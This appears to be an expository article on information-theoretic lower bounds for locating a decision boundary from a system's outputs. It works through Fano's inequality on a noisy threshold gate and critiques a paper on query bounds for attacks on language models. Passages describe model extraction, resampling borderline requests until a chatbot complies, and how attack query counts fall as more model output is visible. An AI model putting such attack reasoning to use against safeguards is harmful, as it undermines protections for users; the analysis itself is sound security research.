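# Information-theoretic limits on locating a system's decision boundary from its outputs

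## What a decision boundary is, and what it means to locate one

A decision boundary separates the inputs to which a system gives one answer from those to which it gives another. A spam filter has one between the mail it delivers and the mail it discards, and a lender's scoring rule has one between the applicants it approves and those it rejects. Operators often keep the boundary's exact position secret. An outsider who can't see the system's workings then has to infer the position from inputs and the system's answers to them, and the question is how many answers that takes.

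Several fields study how to locate a decision boundary, under different names. Statisticians speak of active learning, in which a learner picks the examples whose labels it most needs. Security researchers speak of extraction, which means using a system's answers to build a copy of the system or of its boundary. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, trace this work back to a 2005 attack by Lowd and Meek. Information theory contributes lower limits, which are results of the form "no method can do this with fewer than n answers". Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call these limits algorithm-independent because they apply even to methods that nobody has invented yet. But each limit holds only for an exact statement of what the system is, what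 the outsider sees and what counts as success.

### From a fixed cut-off to a 50% point

Here, a system is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer for every input x. If the only answers are "accept" and "reject", the system is fully described by η(x), the probability that it accepts x. In a deterministic system, η(x) is always 0 or 1, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes.

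A fraud filter comes close to this case. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the payments company gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99 and by default treats 75 or above as high risk. A shop that refuses every high-risk payment therefore has its boundary between 74 and 75. Under the newer arrangement in Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, however, software manages the blocking threshold automatically, so the boundary may move while somebody is still collecting answers. A cardholder sees only whether a payment goes through, so the boundary they face depends on amounts, cards and addresses, and is far more complicated than a cut between two whole numbers.

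A chatbot that declines some requests is a random system. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew different kinds of reply under different combinations. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest next word, 5% to 12% of requests changed label from one seed to another. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding in the hardware and partly to mistakes by the second model that labelled the replies. Larger and newer models are inconsistent as well. In the tests for *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), requests at one level were refused 57% of the time. For such a request, we can only state how often the model refuses.

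The usual convention puts the boundary of a random system at the 50% point. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) defines it as the set of x with η(x) = 1/2. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, use a slightly wider definition for inputs on a line: the boundary is a point with η below 1/2 on one side and at or above 1/2 on the other. The two definitions differ when η jumps, say from 0.9 to 0.1, without taking the value 1/2. The first then gives no boundary, while the second places it at the jump. A jump makes the boundary easier to locate because answers stay informative right up to it. Where η passes smoothly through 1/2, answers near the boundary are almost evenly random and give almost no information about where it is. Castro and Nowak expect the smooth case to be the common one in practice, since errors in measuring the inputs blur any jump.

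When a system can give more than two answers, its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top answers tie. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines it this way for neural networks. This definition is unworkable for a language model if every possible text counts as a separate answer. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) count roughly 10^169,790 regions for one model with 8 billion parameters. They avoid this problem by sampling a limited number of texts per prompt and comparing the two most likely ones.

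The other remedy is to sort replies into a few kinds beforehand. Larsen uses three: refuse, partial and comply. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a single refusal probability for each prompt and locates the boundary with pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in intent. But sorting makes the boundary depend on the sorter. For one of Larsen's models, 32% of requests had changing labels under one judge model and 27.3% under another.

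### The observer and the trace

An observer is anyone who tries to locate the boundary from the system's answers alone. The observer may be an attacker, an auditor or a puzzled user, and the mathematics is the same for all of them. The observer has a trace of length n, which is a record of n inputs and the system's n answers to them.

Traces differ in how their inputs were chosen. A passive observer sees answers to inputs that others drew, as when someone reads a log of declined payments. An active observer chooses each input based on earlier answers, as when someone tries a purchase of 400 dollars and, when it fails, tries 200. Castro and Nowak define sampling as passive if the inputs are independent of the answers, and as active if each input may depend in any way on the earlier inputs and answers, and on the observer's own random choices. By this definition, a person who writes out a list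 of test inputs in advance and never revises it is a passive observer.

The observer also starts with a candidate set, which contains the M boundaries it considers possible before seeing any answer. *Daydreaming* (2026), a paper on copying an AI agent's hidden skills by giving it tasks, assumes M equally likely skills and an attacker who names one of them after a limited number of calls. The candidate set sometimes describes what an observer really doesn't know, but more often it is constructed for a proof. Scarlett and Cevher explain that the prover picks M cases that are hard to tell apart and shows that the observer fails on them. The failure carries over to the full problem because the worst case overall is at least as bad as the average over those M cases. They admit that choosing the cases is something of an art.

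### Four meanings of "located"

Suppose the observer announces a result. It could be a success in any of four senses.

Exact identification means that the observer has picked the true boundary from the candidate set. If the set does not contain the true boundary, even the best choice is wrong.

Bounded location error means that the estimated position θ̂ of a boundary on a scale is within a set distance ε of its true position θ, or |θ̂ − θ| ≤ ε. This is usually the most one can ask for on a continuous scale. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an attack that uses inputs close to the boundary, because a computer's finite precision makes inputs exactly on it hard to find.

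Bounded disagreement limits how often the estimated and true boundaries give different answers, rather than how far apart they are. Their answers may differ on at most a set share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a disagreement figure has no meaning without that distribution. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call the corresponding agreement "fidelity".

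Functional equivalence means that the copy agrees with the original on every input, including inputs that no ordinary user would send. For random systems, agreement means that the same answer is more likely in both. Jagielski and colleagues describe functional equivalence as the hardest goal achievable by someone who sees only inputs and outputs.

An estimate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a filter accepts scores below 0.500 and the observer estimates the boundary at 0.501. The location error is 0.001, well within a tolerance of 0.01, but the copy is not functionally equivalent because it accepts a score of 0.5005, which the filter rejects. The amount of disagreement depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, disagreement is 0.1%, the same number as the location error, and Castro and Nowak rely on this coincidence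 when they measure success in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*. If 30% of payments score between 0.500 and 0.501, the same estimate disagrees with the filter on 30% of payments. If no payment scores between 0.4 and 0.6, an estimate of 0.4 has a location error of 0.1 but disagrees with the filter on no payments.

Two systems can also disagree so rarely that it is practically impossible to find an input showing they are not equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks whose output differs from zero on only a tiny fraction of inputs. By their formula, a network nine units wide, reading values with 256 levels each, can have a nonzero output on only about one input in 16.8 million. A copy that always outputs zero would look perfect in nearly any test, and in the worst case an observer would have to try about 16.8 million inputs to find the difference.

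### Tasks that resemble locating a boundary

Detecting that a decision boundary exists is much easier than locating it. If a deterministic filter accepts one payment and refuses another, it must have a boundary, but those two results may do very little to narrow down where it is.

Finding a single input on the far side of the boundary is another aim, and often an attacker's only one. If a chatbot grants a forbidden request one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, then 20 attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The attacker can succeed this way while learning hardly anything about the boundary. Larsen makes the related point that adversaries can exploit borderline requests by sampling again.

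Recovering a model's parameters, the numbers inside a neural network, requires more information than locating its boundary, and no record of inputs and outputs can determine the parameters exactly. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a common kind of network, you can multiply the weights going into a unit by a positive number and divide the weights coming out by the same number without changing any output. Reordering the units also leaves the outputs unchanged. Inputs and outputs can therefore identify, at best, a family of networks that all behave alike. Chen and colleagues report separate error figures for the extracted function and the extracted weights.

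### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Lower bounds on the length of a trace compare the information the observer needs with the information the answers can provide. *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* (Scarlett, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the three quantities used to measure this information. All three are in bits when the logarithms have base 2. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

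Entropy measures the uncertainty about something before one observes it. An outcome of probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, and entropy is the average of this over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict. For M equally likely outcomes, the entropy is log₂ M.

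Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing something related. If a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and misreports the result one time in ten, the listener has 1 bit of uncertainty before the report. Afterwards the listener is 90% sure and 0.47 bits remain, so the report carried 0.53 bits. The report would carry no information if the friend were wrong half the time, but it would carry the full bit if the friend were always wrong, because the listener could simply reverse it.

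KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how easily data from one probability distribution can be told apart from data from another. For distributions P and Q it is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. If P is the coin with 90% heads and Q is the fair coin, D(P‖Q) is about 0.53 bits and D(Q‖P) is about 0.74, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In n tosses of Q, the probability of getting the proportions typical of P is roughly 2^(−nD(P‖Q)). For 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, this gives 2^−53, while the exact probability is close to 2^−56.

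The figure 0.53 appears twice because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the report's distribution when the truth is known and its distribution when the truth is unknown. For the unreliable friend, those are the 90% coin and the fair coin. The same reasoning applies to boundaries. For a chosen input, the system's answer is a coin toss whose bias may depend on which of two candidate boundaries is the true one. If the input lies on the same side of both boundaries and the system treats it the same way in both cases, the bias is the same, so the divergence is zero and no number of repetitions at that input will separate the candidates.

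### A gate with 1,024 possible thresholds

A small example illustrates most of the theory. A gate receives scores between 0 and 1 and accepts every score below a threshold θ. The threshold is at one of 1,024 positions (1/1,024, 2/1,024 and so on up to 1), and the observer initially considers them all equally likely. So M is 1,024, and the observer's initial uncertainty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

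Noise flips each answer with probability p, which is less than 1/2 and known to the observer. The flips are independent, even when the observer submits the same score twice. In the earlier notation, η(x) equals 1 − p for scores below the threshold and p for scores at or above it. The boundary is a jump of height 1 − 2p, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1/2. The most similar published problem is Castro and Nowak's threshold problem, in which the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the probability of each answer stays a fixed margin away from 1/2.

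These choices make the gate's boundary easier to locate than that of most real systems. The boundary is a single fixed point, and repeating a question always gives new evidence, whereas a chatbot at temperature 0 mostly repeats its earlier reply. Scarlett cautions that models simple enough to analyse may be over-simplified. The scores also need to be fine-grained. Two neighbouring thresholds differ only on a strip of scores 1/1,024 wide, so if scores came in whole hundredths, many of the 1,024 candidates would give identical answers to every possible input, and the observer could reach functional equivalence without identifying θ. The gate therefore takes any score between 0 and 1, so that naming the exact candidate and building an equivalent copy amount to the same thing.

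The amount of information in an answer depends on the score. Without noise, the answer at 0.5 splits the candidates evenly and carries 1 bit. At 0.9, only 103 of the 1,024 candidates lie above the score, so the observer can mostly predict a rejection and the answer carries about 0.47 bits. At 0 and at 1, all candidates give the same answer, so it carries no information. With p = 0.1, the answer at 0.5 carries 0.53 bits, the same as the unreliable friend's report. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) describes such searches as communication: the unknown position is a message, and each query sends part of it over a channel that flips a symbol with probability p. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends this description to systems whose two answer probabilities lie just below and just above some level other than one half. When p is 0, an active observer who halves the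 remaining range with every question needs ten answers to receive the whole ten-bit message.

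## How KL divergence and Fano's inequality bound the observer's error

Halving the range finds the noiseless gate's threshold in ten answers, but showing that the observer can't manage with fewer requires a proof that covers every possible strategy. The usual proof treats the search as a guessing game in which one of the candidates is picked at random, and the observer collects answers and guesses which one it was. The proof shows that the answers hold too little information for the guess to be right often enough. KL divergence gives the better bounds when there are two candidates, and mutual information when there are many.

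### Telling two thresholds apart

Suppose the observer knows that the gate's threshold is at either 0.25 or 0.75. A score of 0.5 lies between the two, so the gate accepts it with probability p if the threshold is at 0.25 and 1 − p if it is at 0.75. Let P be the distribution of the whole trace when the threshold is at 0.25, and Q the distribution when it is at 0.75.

Any rule for deciding between the two thresholds is defined by the set A of traces after which the observer names 0.25. The observer errs with probability 1 − P(A) if the threshold is at 0.25, and with probability Q(A) if it is at 0.75. These add up to 1 − [P(A) − Q(A)]. The total variation distance between P and Q, or TV, is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same trace. So the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − TV, and the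 larger of them is at least (1 − TV)/2. This is Le Cam's two-point bound.

TV is awkward to compute for long traces, whereas KL divergence adds up answer by answer. If D is the divergence D(P‖Q) in bits, then TV² ≤ 1 − 2^(−D). To prove this, let B be the sum of √(P(t)Q(t)) over all traces t. For each trace, P(t)Q(t) is the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger. The smaller ones add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives B² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV². But B is also the average of √(Q(t)/P(t)) when P generates the traces. Since the logarithm is concave, log₂ B is at least the average of ½ log₂(Q(t)/P(t)), which is −D/2, and therefore B² ≥ 2^(−D). Combining the two inequalities and putting the result into Le Cam's bound gives

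larger error ≥ ½ (1 − √(1 − 2^(−D))).

It remains to find D. The observer chooses each score by looking at earlier answers and cannot see the threshold, so the rule for choosing scores is the same under both candidates and adds nothing to D. Each answer adds at most d = (1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p), which is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − p and one that does so with probability p. This is 2.54 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.117 bits at p = 0.4. After n answers D is at most nd, so an observer who wants an error of at most ε under either threshold needs

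n ≥ log₂(1/(4ε(1 − ε))) / d.

For ε = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the bound is one answer, which is exactly right because a single answer is wrong one time in ten. For the same ε and p = 0.4, the bound is 13 answers, while a majority vote needs about 40. The bound can therefore be too low by a constant factor, but it grows as the observer requires more certainty, with each tenfold cut in a small ε adding about 3.3/d answers.

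Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) give a more general theorem with the same condition in *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy*. It concerns two candidates for which the losses of any estimate, one under each candidate, add up to at least 2Δ. With location error as the loss, thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 satisfy this with Δ = 0.25. If the divergence between the two traces stays below log(1/(4δ(1 − δ))) under every strategy, no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than Δ with probability 1 − δ.

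Many papers instead link the two measures with Pinsker's inequality, which in nats is TV² ≤ D/2. It is simpler, but it gives a weak bound when ε is small. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies how many judgements from an inattentive person are needed to tell which of two items is better, and derives a bound of the Pinsker form, n ≥ 2(1 − 2ε)²/d, with d in nats. At p = 0.1 an answer from the gate has d = 1.76 nats, so this bound never requires more than two answers, however small ε becomes.

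### Fano's inequality for many candidates

The two-point bound is far too weak for the full gate. At p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it still gives a minimum of one answer, because it doesn't account for the other 1,022 thresholds. Fano's inequality includes the size of the candidate set.

Let V be the true candidate, drawn uniformly from M possibilities, let V̂ be the one that the observer names, and let e be the probability that they differ. The proof asks how much uncertainty about V can remain for someone who knows V̂. Scarlett and Cevher explain it with two questions. Is V̂ right? The reply to that carries at most H₂(e) bits, where H₂(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, and this is never more than 1 bit. If V̂ is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens a share e of the time, V is one of the other M − 1 candidates, and saying which takes at most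 log₂(M − 1) bits on average. So the remaining uncertainty is at most

H₂(e) + e log₂(M − 1).

To prove this, let E indicate whether V̂ is wrong. V and V̂ determine E, so the uncertainty about V given V̂ equals the joint uncertainty about V and E given V̂. The chain rule for entropy splits this into the uncertainty about E plus the uncertainty about V once E is also known, which are the two terms above.

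The uncertainty about V was log₂ M bits at the start, and it falls by the mutual information I between V and V̂. What remains is therefore log₂ M − I. Replacing H₂(e) by 1 and M − 1 by M makes the upper limit slightly larger and the formula much simpler: log₂ M − I ≤ 1 + e log₂ M, or

e ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

The observer computes V̂ from the trace, and by the data processing inequality, no computation on the trace can add information about V. We can therefore let I be the information the whole trace contains about V, so that the bound does not depend on how the observer makes the guess.

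With M = 2 the short formula is useless, since its right-hand side is −I. Scarlett and Cevher advise going back to the longer one, which for two equally likely candidates becomes H₂(e) ≥ 1 − I. At p = 0.1, even this inequality allows an error of zero after two answers, because the crude count of 0.53 bits each lets them carry 1.06 bits, more than the one bit needed to tell the candidates apart.

### Why adaptive questions do not escape the limit

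An active observer chooses each score using earlier answers, which depend on the threshold. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information that n scores and answers give about the threshold into a sum of n terms. The i-th term is the information that the i-th score and answer add once the first i − 1 pairs are known.

The score adds no information, because the observer chose it based on the earlier part of the trace. The answer adds at most C, the leakage per answer, provided that C is a limit in every state of knowledge the observer could reach. Hence I ≤ nC. Choosing scores adaptively helps the observer learn close to C at each step, but never more than C.

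The gate's answer has two possible values, so its entropy is at most 1 bit. Someone who knew the threshold would still have H₂(p) bits of uncertainty about the answer, because noise may flip it. An answer can therefore give at most C = 1 − H₂(p) bits of information about the threshold, whatever the observer already believes. C is 1 bit without noise, 0.531 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.029 bits at p = 0.4.

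Scarlett and Cevher compare this argument with the proof for messages sent over a noisy channel with feedback. They note that a sender can choose each symbol based on the message, while an observer has to choose every query from the trace alone, without knowing V.

### How many answers the gate takes

Suppose the observer wants to name the exact threshold with an error probability of at most 0.1. With M = 1,024, Fano's inequality implies that the answers must supply at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. Dividing by the leakage per answer gives a minimum of 8 answers without noise, 16 at p = 0.1 and 276 at p = 0.4. The longer form of the inequality raises the requirement to 8.53 bits and the minimum to 9, 17 and 294 answers.

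| Noise p | Leakage per answer (bits) | Fewest answers, short form | Fewest answers, longer form | Largest pairwise divergence (bits) | Fewest answers, pairwise version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | infinite | no bound |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 16 | 17 | 2.54 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 276 | 294 | 0.117 | 69 |

The observer may not be able to reach any of these minimums. For the noiseless gate, direct counting gives a tighter bound than Fano's inequality. Nine yes-or-no answers can produce at most 512 different traces, and the observer names one candidate after each trace, so at least half of the 1,024 candidates are never named. The observer therefore needs ten answers. Fano's inequality gives a slightly lower minimum because it allows information to be spread over the candidates in any way, including ways that no actual trace allows.

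The last two columns of the table use a common shortcut, which is to bound the mutual information by the largest KL divergence between any two candidates' answer distributions instead of computing it. Xing proves a version that holds for adaptively chosen queries and lets the limit on the divergence vary from one answer to the next. If dₜ is the limit for answer t in bits, the error is at least 1 − (d₁ + … + dₙ + 1)/log₂ M. For preference labels, many careless judgements can therefore be less informative than a few careful ones.

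For the gate, the shortcut overestimates the mutual information by a factor of four or more. At p = 0.1 the mutual information is the divergence of a 90% coin from a fair one, which is 0.531 bits. The pairwise version compares the 90% coin with the opposite candidate's coin, which lands heads 10% of the time, and that divergence is 2.54 bits. The ratio falls towards 4 as p approaches 1/2. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, because the pairwise figure becomes infinite while an answer still carries at most 1 bit. Comparing every candidate with one suitable reference distribution can avoid the overestimate, and Scarlett and Cevher usually find this slightly simpler. With the fair coin as the reference, the result is exactly the mutual information, 0.531 bits.

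### When the premises fail

The figures for the gate assume a candidate set of known size. If the observer learns that the operator only uses multiples of 1/16, sixteen candidates remain, the required information drops to 2.6 bits, and the minimum falls to 3, 5 and 90 answers at the three noise levels. An operator who kept quoting the figures for 1,024 thresholds would overstate the protection. If the set omits the true threshold, no number of answers will let the observer identify it. The proof also assumes the observer knows the noise level. An observer who must estimate it too has a harder task, so the lower bound still applies.

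The bound on the observer's average error depends on the uniform prior. If 91% of operators leave the threshold at a factory setting, an observer can guess that setting without any queries and be wrong only 9% of the time. When the prior is not uniform, its entropy replaces log₂ M as the initial uncertainty, and in this example that entropy is at most 1.34 bits. The 8-bit requirement still applies to an observer who must keep the error at or below 0.1 for every possible threshold, because the worst-case error is at least as large as the average error under a uniform prior. Always guessing the factory setting does not meet that error limit, because the guess is wrong for every other threshold.

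Capped leakage is the easiest premise to get wrong. The gate draws fresh noise for every answer. If it instead tossed a biased coin once per session and flipped either all of its answers or none, each answer taken alone would be just as noisy. But the observer could submit a score of 0, which is below every possible threshold, and learn from the reply whether the session's answers are flipped. Although that reply would carry no information about the threshold, it would let the observer correct every later one. Ten more questions would then identify the threshold with certainty, for a total of 11, whereas the bound for fresh noise at p = 0.1 was 16.

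A cap on the information leaked per answer may hold for the first question but fail for later ones. Scarlett and Cevher warn that a uniform V need not stay uniform once the observer has chosen queries based on earlier answers. For example, a service might hide one of four keywords and a ten-bit code. It reveals the keyword to anyone who asks for it, but reveals the code only in reply to the right keyword. An observer who knows neither gains 2 bits by asking for the keyword, or 3.31 bits on average by guessing it, so a cap based on the first question would allow at most 6.62 bits from two questions. Yet asking for the keyword and then using it yields 12 bits. The cap therefore has to be the maximum leakage per answer over everything the observer might know by then.

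The cap must also cover everything the observer sees, so a limit computed from yes-or-no answers alone does not hold for an observer who also records response times. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried 0.0001 bits about how large the difference between the bars was, while their response times carried 0.035 bits.

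### Being close instead of exactly right

For most purposes an estimate near the true boundary is good enough, and it requires less information because the observer in effect only has to pick out the right cluster of candidates. In Scarlett and Cevher's version of Fano's inequality for this case, log₂ M becomes log₂(M/N), where N is the largest number of candidates that lie within the tolerance of any one estimate.

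With a tolerance of 0.01 on the gate, an estimate can be close enough to as many as 21 thresholds, so M/N is about 49. An error probability of 0.1 then requires 4.05 bits, roughly half of what exact identification requires. Getting those bits takes at least 5 answers without noise, 8 at p = 0.1 and 140 at p = 0.4. Closeness can also be measured by something other than an ordinary distance, such as the share of inputs on which a candidate and the estimate disagree. N is then the largest number of candidates that disagree with a single estimate on no more than the permitted share of inputs.

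If the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the problem doesn't fix the number of candidates, M, so the prover has to choose it. Candidates spaced 0.02 apart work for a tolerance of just under 0.01, because any estimate that close to the true candidate is closer to it than to the others. An observer who could estimate the threshold that well could also name the candidate, so Fano's limit on naming the candidate also limits estimation. According to Scarlett and Cevher, the prover wants many candidates, close enough together to be hard to tell apart but far enough apart for a good estimate to single one out.

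### Extensions to interactive settings

Proofs about interaction have gone wrong, even though the chain rule makes adaptive questions look easy to handle. *Interactive Inference under Information Constraints* (Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, 2020) studies a server that learns about an unknown distribution from many users, each of whom holds one sample and may send only a short or deliberately noisy message. The server can choose what to ask of each user based on earlier messages. Several earlier papers had claimed lower bounds for this setting. Acharya and colleagues found technical gaps in most of them and attribute these gaps to correlations that build up through the interaction.

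Their own proof deals with the correlations directly and shows that interaction doesn't reduce the number of users needed to estimate the distribution by more than a constant factor under either kind of restriction. They also construct a family of permitted messages with which interaction does help in a different task, testing whether the distribution is uniform. For a distribution over 2k values, the number of users needed falls from the order of k/ε² to the order of k^(3/4)/ε², where ε is now the departure from uniformity to be detected. With k = 10,000, that is a tenfold reduction, up to constants.

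Newer work does not require a finite candidate set. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) restates and proves an interactive Fano inequality from earlier work. The inequality compares the real observer with one whose trace is drawn from a reference distribution, independent of the true boundary. This second observer can succeed only by luck, with probability ρ. The proof reduces each trace to a single bit, success or failure. This cannot increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between a coin with the real observer's success rate and a coin with success rate ρ is at most the average divergence between the real traces and the reference. If the reference is the distribution of real traces averaged over all candidates, this average divergence equals the mutual information I.

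For the gate with 1,024 thresholds, ρ is 1/1,024, and the new inequality becomes the longer form of Fano's inequality, which gives the same 8.53 bits. The new inequality also applies when the threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the proof doesn't require choosing a spacing between thresholds. In that case, an estimate made from an irrelevant trace lies within 0.01 of the threshold with probability at most 0.02. Raising that probability to 0.9 takes at least 4.61 bits, so the observer needs at least 5 answers without noise, 9 at p = 0.1 and 159 at p = 0.4.

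Bongole and colleagues then extend the inequality from success or failure to any bounded function of the loss. They introduce a random bit that equals 1 with a probability given by that function, and the earlier proof then applies. This lets them bound the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases, which matters when a rare large error does more harm than many small ones.

### A claim about attacks on language models

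In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) apply these tools to attacks on language models. In their set-up, each reply depends on the query, a hidden property T and fresh randomness, and I_max is the most information about T that a single query can reveal. Their main theorem states that every adaptive strategy needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I_max queries to identify T with an error of at most ε. They claim this for any T, including one with only two values.

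The gate gives a counterexample when the threshold is equally likely to be at 0.25 or 0.75. Without noise, one answer carries 1 bit and identifies the threshold, yet the formula gives 10 queries for ε = 0.001. The formula also fails with noise. At p = 0.1, each answer carries 0.531 bits, and the formula gives 19 queries. An observer who submits 0.5 nine times and takes the majority answer errs only if noise flips at least five of the nine answers, which has a probability of 0.0009. Stopping as soon as one answer leads the other by four is even quicker, taking five answers on average and erring with a probability of about 0.00015. Kaneko and Baldwin use this same test, a sequential probability ratio test, to argue that their bound is tight.

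The error is in the last step of the proof. By Fano's inequality, N queries must satisfy N × I_max ≥ H(T) − h, where H(T) is the initial uncertainty about T and h is the uncertainty that an error of ε may leave. Kaneko and Baldwin note that h is less than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N × I_max is at least log₂(1/ε). But h is subtracted, so its upper bound implies only that N × I_max exceeds H(T) − log₂(1/ε), which is negative in the example. A property with two values never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty, so Fano's inequality cannot require more than 1 bit, however small ε is. For ε = 0.001 it requires 0.989 bits, or two answers at p = 0.1. A smaller problem is that they define I_max by the uncertainty before the first query. Adaptive strategies can exceed this kind of cap, as the keyword example shows.

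Their version for many candidates holds up. If T has K equally likely values and the replies are independent draws once T is fixed, they derive

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I,

where I is the information in one reply. This is Fano's inequality with the leakage per answer put in. They treat the information in N replies as exactly N times I, although replies often overlap and carry less, but the proof only needs it to be no more than N times I.

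They then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε), which is valid if K is large enough. For ε = 0.001, K must be at least 2,016. If K is fixed and ε shrinks, the condition eventually fails, and the bound levels off near (log₂ K − 1)/I. Their formula for a continuous T also levels off. It contains the logarithm of the ratio of range to tolerance, which is constant when both are fixed. They say that a term growing like log₂(1/ε) becomes dominant, but the formula then has no such term. So Fano's inequality doesn't support their summary that the number of queries grows as log(1/ε)/I for every kind of target.

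For two candidates, the number of answers grows with log(1/ε), as the two-point bound showed, but the divisor is KL divergence. At p = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that bound gives 4 answers, which is consistent with the majority vote of nine. Kaneko and Baldwin conflate mutual information with KL divergence. They write that for two equally likely values, mutual information is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. On the gate, that average is 2.54 bits, nearly five times the mutual information and more than a two-valued property can have. In an appendix, they define "mutual information" as an expected log-likelihood ratio, which is a KL divergence. Reading I as KL divergence would lower their figure from 19 queries to 4. The formula would still sometimes be slightly too high. For ε = 0.1, it would give 2 queries when one is enough.

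Their experiments cover seven language models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several open models. For each model, they recorded how many queries an attack took to succeed and estimated how much information about success one reply carried. They varied this amount by showing the attacker more or less of the model's output. According to their abstract, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred with token probabilities added, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning.

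Kaneko and Baldwin then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the query count against the logarithm of the estimated leakage. A slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03 for adaptive attacks, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks with a fixed set of queries. They report that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1 (p > 0.05), though their table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1.

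The adaptive slopes are good evidence that the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage in these tests. They aren't evidence for log₂(1/ε) over any other numerator, because a bound of the form "bits needed divided by bits per answer" predicts a slope of −1 however many bits are needed. The tests also count the queries an attack needs to succeed once, not the queries needed to locate the model's boundary.

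The leakage figures are also estimates. Kaneko and Baldwin trained neural networks to detect the link between replies and success, using three methods that each aim to give a lower bound on the true mutual information, and kept the largest result. If a network misses part of the link, the true leakage is higher than the estimate. An operator who divided by that estimate to set a query limit would set it too high.

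## How the choice of queries and the noise set the number of answers needed

No choice of queries can locate the threshold in fewer answers than the minimum from Fano's inequality, and most choices need far more. Bisection finds the noiseless gate's threshold in ten answers. The observer submits 0.5, learns which half contains the threshold, submits the midpoint of that half, and repeats.

A passive observer who reads a log of random scores needs many more answers, because two neighbouring thresholds fit the log equally well until a score lands in the strip between them, which is 1/1,024 wide. After 1,024 random scores, there is still a 37% chance, or (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, that none has landed there. The observer can then only guess one of the thresholds that fit the log, such as the lowest. This guess is wrong whenever no score has landed in the strip just below the true threshold, and it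 takes about 2,360 random scores to reduce the probability of that to 10%.

Listing the scores in advance helps a little, because the observer can put one score in each strip. But the gate accepts every score up to some point and rejects the rest, so a list of m scores can produce only m + 1 different sets of answers. To be right 90% of the time, the observer needs a list of 921 scores.

If the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, bisection leaves an interval of width 2^−n after n answers, and its midpoint is within 2^−(n+1) of the threshold, as Castro and Nowak note. Locating the threshold to within ε therefore takes about log₂(1/ε) answers, or six for ε = 0.01. With n random scores, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is typically about 1/n away. The midpoint between those two scores misses the threshold by more than ε with probability of about e^(−2nε), so an observer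 who accepts a 10% risk of such a miss needs about 1.15/ε scores, or 115 for ε = 0.01. An evenly spaced list needs 49. Making ε ten times smaller adds three or four answers for the active observer and multiplies the passive observer's number by ten.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, quote the same two rates, log(1/ε) and 1/ε, and apply them to attacks on commercial prediction services. They argue that such an attacker is an unusually strong active learner because it can make up any input, whereas the learner in most work on active learning picks from a supply of natural examples.

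### Searching with unreliable answers

Plain bisection is unreliable when answers are noisy, because one false answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. At p = 0.1, all ten answers are correct only 35% of the time. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer reduces the error. With five repetitions per question, the total error is just above 8%, but this takes 50 answers, while the longer form of Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 17.

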